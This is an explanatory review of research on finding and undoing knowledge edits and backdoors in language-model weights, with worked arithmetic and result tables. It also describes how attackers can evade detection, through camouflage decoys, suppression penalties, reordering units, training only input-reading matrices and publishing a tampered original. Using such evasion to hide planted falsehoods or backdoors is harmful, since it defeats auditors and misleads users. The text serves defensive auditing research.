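ROME changes a matrix in a regular pattern, so an inspector can look for the edit in the weights without first guessing which fact it altered. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* (May 2025), months before the Red Hat article appeared. The expanded paper, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and added newer models and other editing methods. None of their methods needs the prompt behind the edit, but some need the original model.

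### The trace in the rows

ROME adds a column multiplied by a row to the matrix, which shifts every row along the same line, though by different amounts and in some cases in the opposite direction. Rows that had little in common can therefore become more alike. Cosine similarity measures how alike two rows are by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for rows that point the same way, 0 for rows at right angles and −1 for rows that point in opposite directions.

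In the earlier 2×2 example, the rows of the unedited matrix are (1,0) and (0,1), and their cosine similarity is 0. The edit adds (2,0) to each row, which gives (3,0) and (2,1). Their dot product is 6 and their lengths are 3 and √5, so their cosine similarity is 6/(3√5), or about 0.89. An inspector can calculate this similarity from the edited matrix alone.

The effect is much smaller in a real matrix, which has more than a thousand rows. The edit in the example added twice the length of the original rows, while a real edit adds comparatively little to most rows. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out. If the edit had added (−2,0) to the second row, the similarity would have been −0.89. When a share p of the rows moves one way and the rest move the opposite way by the same amount, the average effect over all pairs is about (2p − 1)² of what it would be if every row moved the same way.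 That is 36% when p is 80%, and zero when p is 50%.

This explains why the trace is clear in the two GPT models, where most rows move the same way, and missing in Llama 3, where about half move the opposite way. Youssef and colleagues found that the average similarity in GPT-2 XL's matrix was 0.00009 before editing and between 0.006 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the kind of fact. In GPT-J, it rose from 0.0002 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053. These values stand out from those of the unedited layers, so the inspector can compare the edited layer with the model's other layers and doesn't need the original model. In Llama 3 8B, the average stayed near zero.

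Edits to GPT-2 XL are also unusually disruptive. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A ROME edit raised it on average from 17.8 to 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama 3.2 3B. A simple perplexity test could therefore expose many edits to GPT-2 XL, but would probably miss edits to Llama 3.2 3B.

The row test has no published false positive rate, since the comparison used the unedited layers of only three models. Harmless fine-tuning could cause a false positive. Merging a rank-8 LoRA adapter moves all the rows within the same eight dimensions, and a rank-1 adapter makes a change of the same form as a ROME edit.

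### Naming the planted answer

Youssef and colleagues also trained a model to decode its own edited weights. They replaced one matrix in a clean copy of the model with an edited version. Instead of a prompt, they gave the model the same five meaningless new tokens each time. They trained one layer, leaving the edited matrix unchanged, until the model responded with the planted answer. They repeated this with 600 edited matrices covering 20 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and employers.

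To inspect a new matrix, Youssef and colleagues put it into the trained model and read the output. The model produced the planted answer 99% of the time for ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and more than 97% of the time for Llama 3. For 11 kinds of fact not in the training set, accuracy was only two points lower on GPT-J and three points lower on Llama 3. The researchers think this works because ROME makes the edited model overfit to the new answer, so that the answer comes up even without the prompt.

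The method needs the original model because the inspector has to make hundreds of practice edits to it. The inspector could already find the altered matrix by subtracting the original weights, but that wouldn't reveal the false answer. Decoding reveals it without a list of suspicious facts. However, all the test matrices contained an edit, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often the method would wrongly report a planted answer in an unedited matrix.

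Someone who learns that an edit promotes "Boston" may still not know that the false fact is about the Eiffel Tower. To narrow this down, Youssef and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the kind of fact from a compressed version of the edited matrix. With two kinds to choose from, it was right 99% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 96% on GPT-J and 92% on Llama 3. With 30 kinds, where guessing would be right about 3% of the time, accuracy fell to 65%, 57% and 27%, so on Llama 3 the result is a useful hint at best.

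### Taking the edit out

An inspector with the original model can undo an edit by copying back the old matrix. Without it, one option is to remove the strongest patterns from the edited matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, or components, in order of size:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a unit column vector, each v is a unit vector in the direction of a row, and the σ values decrease along the list. A strong enough edit should dominate the first few components.

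The matrix with rows (3,0) and (2,1) has two components, of sizes 3.65 and 0.82. The larger one's direction is about (0.99, 0.16), almost the same as the edit's direction, (1,0). Removing it leaves a matrix with rows (0.08, −0.47) and (−0.11, 0.66). The edited key, (1,0), now gives (0.08, −0.11) instead of the planted value, (3,2). The original value, (1,0), is not restored because removing one of only two components destroyed most of the matrix. A real matrix has over a thousand components, so removing a few does much less damage.

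In GPT-2 XL, the first component pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME edit, with a similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several components. Reversing an edit in newer models therefore requires removing more components.

The table gives the results for single edits. A restored output is one whose first token matches the original model's.

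| Method and model | Planted answer named | Original output restored | Components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99% | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 99% | 80.0% | 14 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | over 97% | 80.0% | 15 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% | 54 |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 74.4% | 1 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 71.0% | 1 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% | 475 |
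| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% | 2,162 |

Youssef and colleagues also tried reversing edits made to Qwen2.5 with r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME. Removing 15 components restored the original output in 62.9% of cases, but the model still gave the planted answer in 24.2%. On Llama 3, the same treatment restored the original output in 79.4% of cases, and the model still gave the planted answer in 6.5%.

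Matching one token is a lenient test. One edit made Tim Tebow a soccer player. Before the edit, the model would have continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model wrote "for the New York Jets". This counts as a success because both begin with "for", but the repair only removed the edit and didn't restore the original answer.

Youssef and colleagues also chose the number of components that gave the best results, which an inspector couldn't do without knowing the original answers. That limitation matters little for ROME, because the results hardly change after about the tenth component. It matters much more for AlphaEdit, where removing 2,162 components from a Llama 3 matrix takes away more than half of them, including all the largest, and is likely to damage other answers.

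Decoding may fail on unfamiliar editing methods, and AlphaEdit is the clearest example. Decoding its edits failed almost completely, even though it belongs to the same family as ROME. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's safeguard for existing knowledge, which makes the new answer less prominent in the weights. An attacker who knew about the decoder could use AlphaEdit to evade it. Yet decoding worked very well on MEND, which calculates its changes in a completely different way, so similarity to ROME is a poor guide to whether an edit can be traced.

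Making many edits at once doesn't protect them much from reversal. After 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits, removing components restored 59% of the original outputs on GPT-J, 67% on Mistral and 47% on Qwen2.5. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 81% on GPT-2 XL and 63% on Llama 3, about the same as for single edits. Making the edits in successive batches of 100 gave similar results. But if an attacker hid one falsehood among 999 useful corrections, removing components would undo many of the corrections too.

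### Telling edited weights from clean ones

A reversal method is most useful to someone who already knows that a matrix contains an edit. To detect edits, Youssef and colleagues tested how sensitive a model is to the removal of the matrix's largest components. They had the model continue each of 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens, first with the full matrix and then with 1 to 15 components removed, and counted the distinct continuations of each passage.

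GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 continuations with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.36 and 1.84. The test is promising because it requires neither the original model nor knowledge of the altered fact, and the averages differ even on Llama 3, where the row test fails.

These are only averages, though, and Youssef and colleagues did not report a false positive rate. Whether the test works on a single model depends on how much the scores of edited and clean matrices overlap. The clean scores also come from the original versions of the same models, while an inspector would mostly see fine-tuned models.

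The inspector would also have to check every layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so with a false positive rate of 1% per matrix, about 27% of clean models would produce at least one false positive if the errors were independent. Keeping the rate for the whole model at 1% would require a rate of about 0.03% per matrix.

### One mask for many edits

To find the weights that different edits share, Holmov and colleagues trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. They multiplied each weight by the corresponding number in the mask, which either kept the weight or set it to zero. They trained the mask to make the original answer more probable than the planted one, while setting few weights to zero and keeping the model's outputs close to those of the original model.

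They trained each ROME mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they used 1,000 edits for training and 1,000 for testing, and masked only one of the altered layers. Every model and method had its own mask. An edit counts as reversed in the table if the original answer became more probable than the planted one.

| Method and model | Weights switched off | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
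|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

Holmov and colleagues summarise this as reversing 80% of training edits and over 70% of test edits, which slightly overstates how well the ROME mask for Qwen2.5 did. On ten kinds of fact that were absent from the training, the ROME masks reversed 77% of edits to GPT-2 XL and 59% of those to Llama 3.2, so they had not merely memorised their training facts.

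Training a mask requires the original model's outputs, and anyone who has the original model can reverse an edit more easily without one. The masks are more useful as evidence that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a shared set of weights.

Holmov and colleagues also applied a mask while making new ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They suggest that developers could use masks to protect models against editing. This would be weak protection for an open-weight model. An attacker could start from an unmasked copy or try another layer, since Hase and colleagues found that ROME works in almost every layer. An attacker who needs only one falsehood could also keep trying until an edit succeeds.

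### What happens to the old fact

The masks also suggest that an edit can leave the original fact recoverable. Switching off weights restored the right answer for most unseen edits, and it adds no new information about a particular person or building, so the model must have kept enough information to produce that answer.

To see how an edit overrides this information, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each block contributed to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP block in the edited layer contributed 0.13 to the original answer before the edit and 4.55 to the planted answer afterwards. Attention blocks in later layers then added much more to the planted answer's score. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer changed modestly, and most of the increase came from the attention blocks of layers 19 to 21. The later MLP blocks behaved broadly as before, and the mask removed the extra contribution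 from attention. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit makes later layers attend too strongly to the new signal, which suppresses the old fact without deleting it.

This is plausible, partly because ROME alters only one matrix and leaves the other layers unchanged. It also fits the finding by Cohen and colleagues that edited models often fail to update related facts.

Xie, Cao and colleagues studied a more direct sign that old facts survive in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025). They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. For example, they edited Llama 3 8B to replace Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president of the United States. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but answered "Joe Biden" when they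 put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words.

They tried three kinds of added text, and the table shows how often the edited Llama 3 returned to the old answer.

| Method | Encyclopedia summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question containing the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
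| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These rates are not typical of all edits, because Xie and colleagues selected facts on which the effect occurred. Some of the results may also simply reflect copying, since all three kinds of text mention or describe the old answer and language models often repeat what they have just read. Xie and colleagues traced the effect to particular parts of the later attention blocks, and switching these off in ROME-edited models lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36%. But those parts might be copying the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. Repeating the test with a third, unrelated answer in the added text would help distinguish copying from recall.

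Superficial editing gives an inspector an easy way to check a fact that already seems suspicious. A model that changes its answer when given a hint may contain an edit. But an unedited model may also change its answer, so the inspector should try the same hints on comparable facts.

### Recovering the subject from two sets of weights

An inspector who has the weights from before and after an edit can use the method from Sun and colleagues to identify the edit's subject, which decoding the planted answer does not reveal. The method multiplies the weight change by C, then compares the result with the keys of candidate names.

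The second 2×2 example, where C has rows (5,4) and (4,5), shows why this step matters. The edited key was (1,0), but both rows of the weight change were (2,−1.6), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.78 with the key. Multiplying (2,−1.6) by C gives (3.6,0), which points in the same direction as the key.

With several edits, there is no single direction to compare. Sun and colleagues use SVD to find the N main directions of the multiplied change, where N is the number of edited facts, and put them in the columns of a matrix V. Each candidate key q gets the score

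ρ = ‖Vᵀq‖ / ‖q‖

This is the share of the key's length that lies within those directions. It is 1 if the key lies entirely within them and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. The calculation is adjusted for AlphaEdit because its safeguard removes part of each key.

After 100 simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the method found 94% to 99% of the edited subjects in GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Someone with both sets of weights can therefore find most subjects edited with AlphaEdit, even though the decoder can't recover the planted answers. The method also found every subject edited with ROME, but it was tested on only five ROME edits for each model and dataset.

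The method does not need a narrow list of candidate subjects. When Sun and colleagues expanded the list from 2,000 names to 10 million, the share of subjects they found fell by at most three percentage points. An inspector could therefore start with a huge list of people, companies and places, as long as it included the edited subject. Sun and colleagues also got good results on MEMIT edits when they estimated C from 100 text samples instead of 100,000.

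Finding out what the edit changed about the subject is harder. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the correct sentence template ranked first for 51% of the CounterFact facts and in the top 20 for 94%. On ZsRE, the figures were 33% and 76%. In one failure, an edit had changed the birthplace of the band Anaal Nathrakh, but templates about company headquarters ranked above the correct one. Someone reading the top 20 could still have inferred that the edit concerned a location.

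Sun and colleagues also tested their camouflage, which mixes decoys into the update. The camouflaged update has the same effect on the edited fact but points to misleading subjects. For 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, moderate camouflage moved the true subjects from an average rank of 51 to 394 among 2,000 candidates, and 96% of the edits still worked. Single ROME edits were harder to hide. Even the strongest setting moved the true subject only from first place to about 17th on CounterFact and 30th on ZsRE, so a patient inspector could still find it. This kind of camouflage also doesn't hide that the matrix has changed.

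### Corrections, compression and further training

None of these traces distinguishes a lie from a correction, but recovering the subject and the new answer makes it easier to tell, because a person can then check the claim. This works for the location of the Eiffel Tower but is less conclusive for a claim that a certain company has passed its checks for money laundering.

Compression could make an edit harder to find. Publishers often store weights at lower precision, which rounds every weight. Subtracting the original from a compressed model then gives a difference in every layer, most of it rounding error. An inspector could compress the original in the same way before subtracting, but rounding might have removed or distorted small parts of the edit. The row test should be less affected, because rounding errors are unlikely to line up along one direction. This prediction from the arithmetic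 would need testing on compressed models.

Fine-tuning after the edit is a more serious difficulty, since an attacker can do it deliberately and many honest users do it anyway. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) describes the coexistence of editing and fine-tuning as fragile. If later training removes the falsehood, the user is safe from it even if nobody finds the edit. The danger is that training removes the edit's detectable trace but leaves the falsehood in place.

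Whether SVD can still isolate the edit after fine-tuning depends partly on the relative size of the two changes. The weights differ from the original by E + F, where E is the rank-one edit and F is the change from fine-tuning. If E is much larger than any single component of F, the first SVD component will still be close to the edit and can be used to search for its subject. If F has components of similar size, they will mix with the edit, and the number of components will no longer indicate how many facts someone changed. An attacker can therefore make the edit harder to recover by weakening it or fine-tuning for longer, at some risk of losing the planted fact.

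## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Subtracting the original weights is enough to find a ROME edit, but fine-tuning changes most of the weights whether or not the training data contained anything malicious, so the inspector has to work out what the training taught the model. By October 2025, before the Red Hat article appeared, researchers had published at least two ways of doing this, one based on hidden states and one on weights.

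### Hidden states on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject shifts its hidden states even on unrelated text. They measured and interpreted the shift in four steps.

1. Run both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and record the hidden states of the first five tokens at the middle layer.
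2. Subtract the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts, which gives one vector for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each vector into words. One way is to treat it as a final hidden state and see which tokens score highest. Another, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records what the model predicts.
4. Add a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answers ordinary questions, which pushes the answers towards the subject of its training.

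For a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on risky financial advice, the third step produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". In the fourth step, when asked for a joke, the model recommended high-growth shares.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the training was for. They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent got the broad subject right.

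| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Hidden-state differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences helped far more than extra prompts did. But a grade of 2 for a false-fact model required identifying only the topic, such as cake baking, and the agent usually missed most of the details. The agent also worked from the premise that each model had some training objective to find, so the grades don't show how often it would call a harmless model suspicious.

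Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by favouring baking whatever the input. They took the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state that lay along the difference vector and replaced it with the same part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three models they tested.

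Mixing ordinary documents into the training data is an easy way to weaken the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 documents about a false fact reduced the traces considerably, and with 40,000 ordinary documents the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. On Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 removed the traces but also made the model learn the false facts less well. This drawback was much smaller on Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. An attacker could mix in ordinary documents to hide the training, and a company that trains on varied data would weaken the traces unintentionally. Broad chat training also left little or no trace.

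### Directions in the weight difference

The other early method, from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. In each layer, it does this for the last matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the MLP block. It then applies SVD to each difference and keeps the 20 largest components. Each component has a direction along which the changed matrix pushes the hidden state, so a model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions.

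Their tool, WeightWatch, then monitors the model while it is in use. It computes the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction in ordinary conversations. It flags any prompt that produces a value outside these ranges.

An ordinary prompt raises a false alarm only if it sets a new record in at least one direction. If n prompts come from the same source, the latest has a 1/n chance of holding any given record. With t directions and two records for each, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. This bound is 2.6% for 1,280 directions and 100,000 prompts, and it falls as the tool processes more traffic.

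Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on 13 models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often it flagged prompts containing the trigger, counting alarms up to the end of the model's answer.

| How the backdoor got in | Models | Triggered prompts flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 5 | 67% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
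| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 44% to 100% | 0.76% to 1.20% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 5 | 99% to 100% | 0.50% to 0.84% |

A simpler test, which measured only how far the hidden states had moved from the original model's, caught 12% to 97% of triggered prompts in the last group, with a 2% false positive rate. WeightWatch could also remove the flagged direction from the hidden state, which stopped the backdoor completely in nine of the 13 models.

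These are false positive rates per prompt, so they are not comparable with a false positive rate per model. At a rate of 1.2%, a service receiving a million prompts a day would have 12,000 false alarms. The monitor also cannot show that a model is safe before deployment, because it catches a trigger only when somebody uses it. In the LoRA model with the lowest detection rate, the trigger included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. An attacker could exploit this by choosing common words for the trigger.

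For an audit before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan suggest reading the conversations that produce the most extreme values. They tried this on public models that nobody had deliberately tampered with. In OLMo 7B, many of these conversations asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which they traced to a dataset that OLMo's developers published. The method can therefore find something unexpected in a real model, but a person still has to decide whether it matters.

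### Small doses of bad data

A careful attacker might poison only a small part of the training data. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) fine-tuned models on medical advice, as little as 1% of it harmful, and tried to distinguish them from models trained only on sound advice.

CANARY filters the difference in hidden states through a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary:

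ĥ = W_dec σ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, measures how strongly each feature is present. The function σ keeps the k strongest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder, W_dec, adds the remaining features together. The two b terms are learned constants. Features often correspond to something recognisable, such as a subject or a style of punctuation, so an inspector can choose which to remove.

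Parekh trains the autoencoder on the original model's hidden states. Both models then process 10 to 30 prompts about the subject of the fine-tuning, and CANARY subtracts one model's hidden state at the last token from the other's. It encodes the difference, removes the features that Parekh associates with style, and decodes the rest. The score is the squared length of the result, averaged over the prompts. An inspector compares this score with those of harmless fine-tuned models.

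On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1% to 20%. A test of the model's outputs detected nothing at contamination rates below 7.5%, even though it amplified the differences between the two models' token scores to bring out hidden behaviour.

Parekh's claim that no output-based method works below 7.5% contamination is too strong. The output test used only 30 prompts, and it found four harmful answers at 7.5%. A model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time has a 21% chance of giving none on 30 prompts. In a separate experiment on recognising harmful prompts, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as CANARY, with an AUROC of 0.96 for each.

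The evidence for detection is also limited. Parekh's summary extends the 1% result to four model families, but the detailed results for the other three are for 5% or 10% contamination. None of the four models has more than about 2 billion weights. On SmolLM2 1.7B, the AUROC was about 0.82 because clean models' scores varied much more.

Another reason for caution is that the gap between clean and contaminated models barely grew with the amount of harmful data. Their average scores differed by 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%, so the score may partly reflect some other difference between the training runs. Parekh did check two alternatives, training on a harmless legal persona and on random tokens, and neither raised the score.

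Parekh also tried to evade the detector. Rewriting the harmful advice in clinical language had no effect, and adding noise to the training updates left the AUROC at 0.95 or above. A rank-4 LoRA adapter lowered it to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh calls this evasion self-defeating because a small adapter limits how much harmful behavior an attacker can train into the model, but the AUROC figures alone don't establish that. Small adapters are also common in benign fine-tuning.

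A small informal experiment on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B found an effect similar to CANARY's, but more gradual. Training on data with 5% bad medical advice shifted the hidden states away from those of a model trained on good advice by 28% as much as training on 100% bad advice did. With 10% bad advice, the shift was 45% as large. Language models used as judges detected few problems in the answers when less than 50% of the training data was bad advice, even with prompts optimised to expose bad behaviour. Two models trained on good advice would also differ somewhat, and the 28% can't be converted into a detection rate without knowing by how much.

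### A re-test on larger models

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted CANARY and WeightWatch to models with 7 to 8 billion weights and compared them with their own method, TRACE. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains a model on example answers.

TRACE needs reference models. From the same original, the inspector trains some models to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some on ordinary tasks. Let μ_C be the average weight change for compliance and μ_N the average for the two harmless groups. The inspector then finds the non-negative numbers that best fit the suspect model's weight change:

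ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). For example, if γ_C is 0.3 and γ_N is 0.9, the score is 0.25. The table gives the average AUROC over four models.

| Method | Same data sources as the references | Compliance versus refusal on the same prompts | Different harmful dataset | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CANARY, adapted | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
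| WeightWatch, adapted | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The re-test is somewhat unfair to the older methods. WeightWatch was designed to flag prompts, and Bao and colleagues applied it to different matrices, the ones their LoRA adapters had changed. Parekh had already found CANARY weaker on LoRA. Even so, 0.66 to 0.73 is far below 1.000, and CANARY's original result probably doesn't carry over to larger models without further work.

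TRACE did very well even when only 5% of the training examples were harmful, with an AUROC of 0.995. Its comparison of models trained to comply with models trained to refuse is a strong control, because both groups trained on identical prompts. But the inspector has to know what sort of harm to look for. On models that became toxic only when a trigger appeared, the AUROC was 0.23, so TRACE generally ranked backdoored models as safer than clean ones. After Bao and colleagues added references with the same kind of backdoor, the AUROC rose to 0.72.

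### Reading an adapter's weights

A LoRA adapter shipped as a separate file is already a weight difference, so an inspector can examine it without subtracting anything.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn Qwen2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack an AI application. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the filter approve every malicious input that began by citing a particular internet standard. The filter was still about 96% accurate on normal inputs.

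To detect the backdoor, Lelle calculates the typical size of the change in each of the 196 adapted matrices:

s = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

Here ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA. The detector's score is the standard deviation of s across the matrices. All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, for an AUROC of 1.000. Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four clean scores, so none of them could trigger a false alarm. Even if the threshold had been chosen in advance, zero false alarms on four adapters would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 53%.

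On Qwen2.5 7B, the same score had an AUROC of about 0.65, and the best of 19 related statistics reached only 0.70. The random starting point of the training affected the weights more than the poison did. The threshold Lelle set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. On Llama 3.2 1B, a different statistic separated the adapters perfectly, but this is weak evidence because there were 19 statistics to choose from and only six adapters.

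Other results on adapters conflict. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 20 numbers from each adapter's attention matrices, and it classified every test adapter correctly for three models with 2 billion to 3 billion weights. The language model that Bulut used to review weight changes flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, though it had caught most of the backdoors added by full fine-tuning. When Bulut gave it a comparison of the two models' outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones.

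Bulut's summary of the weights concentrated on the MLP blocks, which those adapters had left unchanged, so it could have failed even if the weights held a trace. An inspector who relies on weights should first check that the method covers the matrices that changed, then calibrate it on clean adapters of the same rank for the same model.

### Attackers who know the method

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weight, hidden-state and output methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B. They converted each method's result into a ranked list of 72,558 words and recorded the position of a word that names the planted behaviour. For the weight and hidden-state methods in the table below, they used a matrix that approximates how later layers transform a direction before it reaches the output. The output method counts the words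 that fine-tuning made more likely on ordinary text.

A trigger made one model mention whales in its answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues also made three versions designed to evade detection. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word, where 1 is ideal.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words suppressed on clean prompts | Units reordered and rescaled | Only input-reading matrices trained |
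|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Hidden states | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

To suppress the whale words, they added a penalty during training whenever the words' combined probability exceeded one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. The penalty removed most of the trace that the hidden-state and output methods rely on, but the backdoor still worked.

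Reordering works because the numbering of units inside an MLP block is arbitrary. Suppose the block's second matrix has rows (1,0) and (0,1). Swapping the two units gives rows (0,1) and (1,0), and if the attacker makes the matching swap in the first matrix, the block computes exactly what it did before. But subtracting the original matrix gives (−1,1) and (1,−1), a large difference that has nothing to do with the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan had acknowledged this weakness in WeightWatch and pointed out that the unusually large difference would itself reveal the attack.

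Training only the matrices that read the hidden state is harder to spot because the weight method compares other matrices, which stay identical to the original's. An inspector should therefore combine a weight method with a hidden-state or output method. An attacker could presumably combine the evasions too, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers tested the weight method on five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and on their suppressed versions. The method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of these 12 settings. But the researchers already knew which words to look for, while a real inspector would have to recognise them in the list. They also examined the input-reading matrices for words the model had learned to detect, which ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors.

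The clean controls make both results less impressive. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In those three cases, the trigger ranked high in the control as well. Refusal words also ranked high in both a LoRA model whose backdoor switched off refusals and its control. An inspector without a control could have mistaken either result for proof of a backdoor.

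### How the tests were built

The methods' scores are hard to compare because the researchers tested them in such different ways.

| Source | Who made the test models | Harmless comparison | Attempts to evade or disrupt detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | The authors made 20, other researchers 13 | Chat-tuned and specialist models, without a false positive rate | Mixing in ordinary data |
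| Zhong and Raghunathan | The authors made 3, other researchers 10 | Ordinary prompts to the backdoored models | Discussed reordering units |
| Parekh | The author | Sound medical advice, a legal persona, random tokens | New wording, noise, small adapters |
| Lelle | The author | Adapters trained without the poisoned examples | A different trigger and other adapter ranks |
| Bao and colleagues | The authors | The same prompts with refusals | Different training settings |
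| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The authors | The same prompts and trigger with normal answers | Suppression, reordering, selective training |

WeightWatch has the best evidence on models made by other people, which matters because researchers can unintentionally build test models that suit their method. Petrowitsch and colleagues have the best controls for backdoors, but they tested only one base model and trained each version once. Their poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the data. In a large, mostly benign training set, the main directions of the weight difference would probably reflect the benign examples.

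A good control can also be impossible to obtain. *SilentCall* (2026), on backdoors in AI agents that use software tools, compares each suspect with a model trained on the same data minus the poisoned half. At both sizes tested, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the original than the control's had. Its hidden states separated clearly from the control's at 8 billion weights but barely at 4 billion. Someone who downloads a suspect model usually cannot build this control, because it requires having the training data and knowing which half to remove.

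### Without a trusted original

All of these methods are much less effective without the original model. Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights instead of their difference from the original weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, and an inspector would not know in advance which kind they had. Tanveer notes that other structural or behavioural signs may still be informative without a trusted copy for comparison.

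A tampered original is more dangerous, because the comparison still appears to work. Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor B to clean weights W and publishes W + B as the original. An honest company then fine-tunes it, which adds a change F. Subtracting the published original gives

(W + B + F) − (W + B) = F

If the original model already contains the backdoor, subtracting its weights from the fine-tuned model's weights reveals only the changes from honest training. Comparing the two models' hidden states has a similar weakness. The inspector therefore needs a copy of the model from before the tampering.

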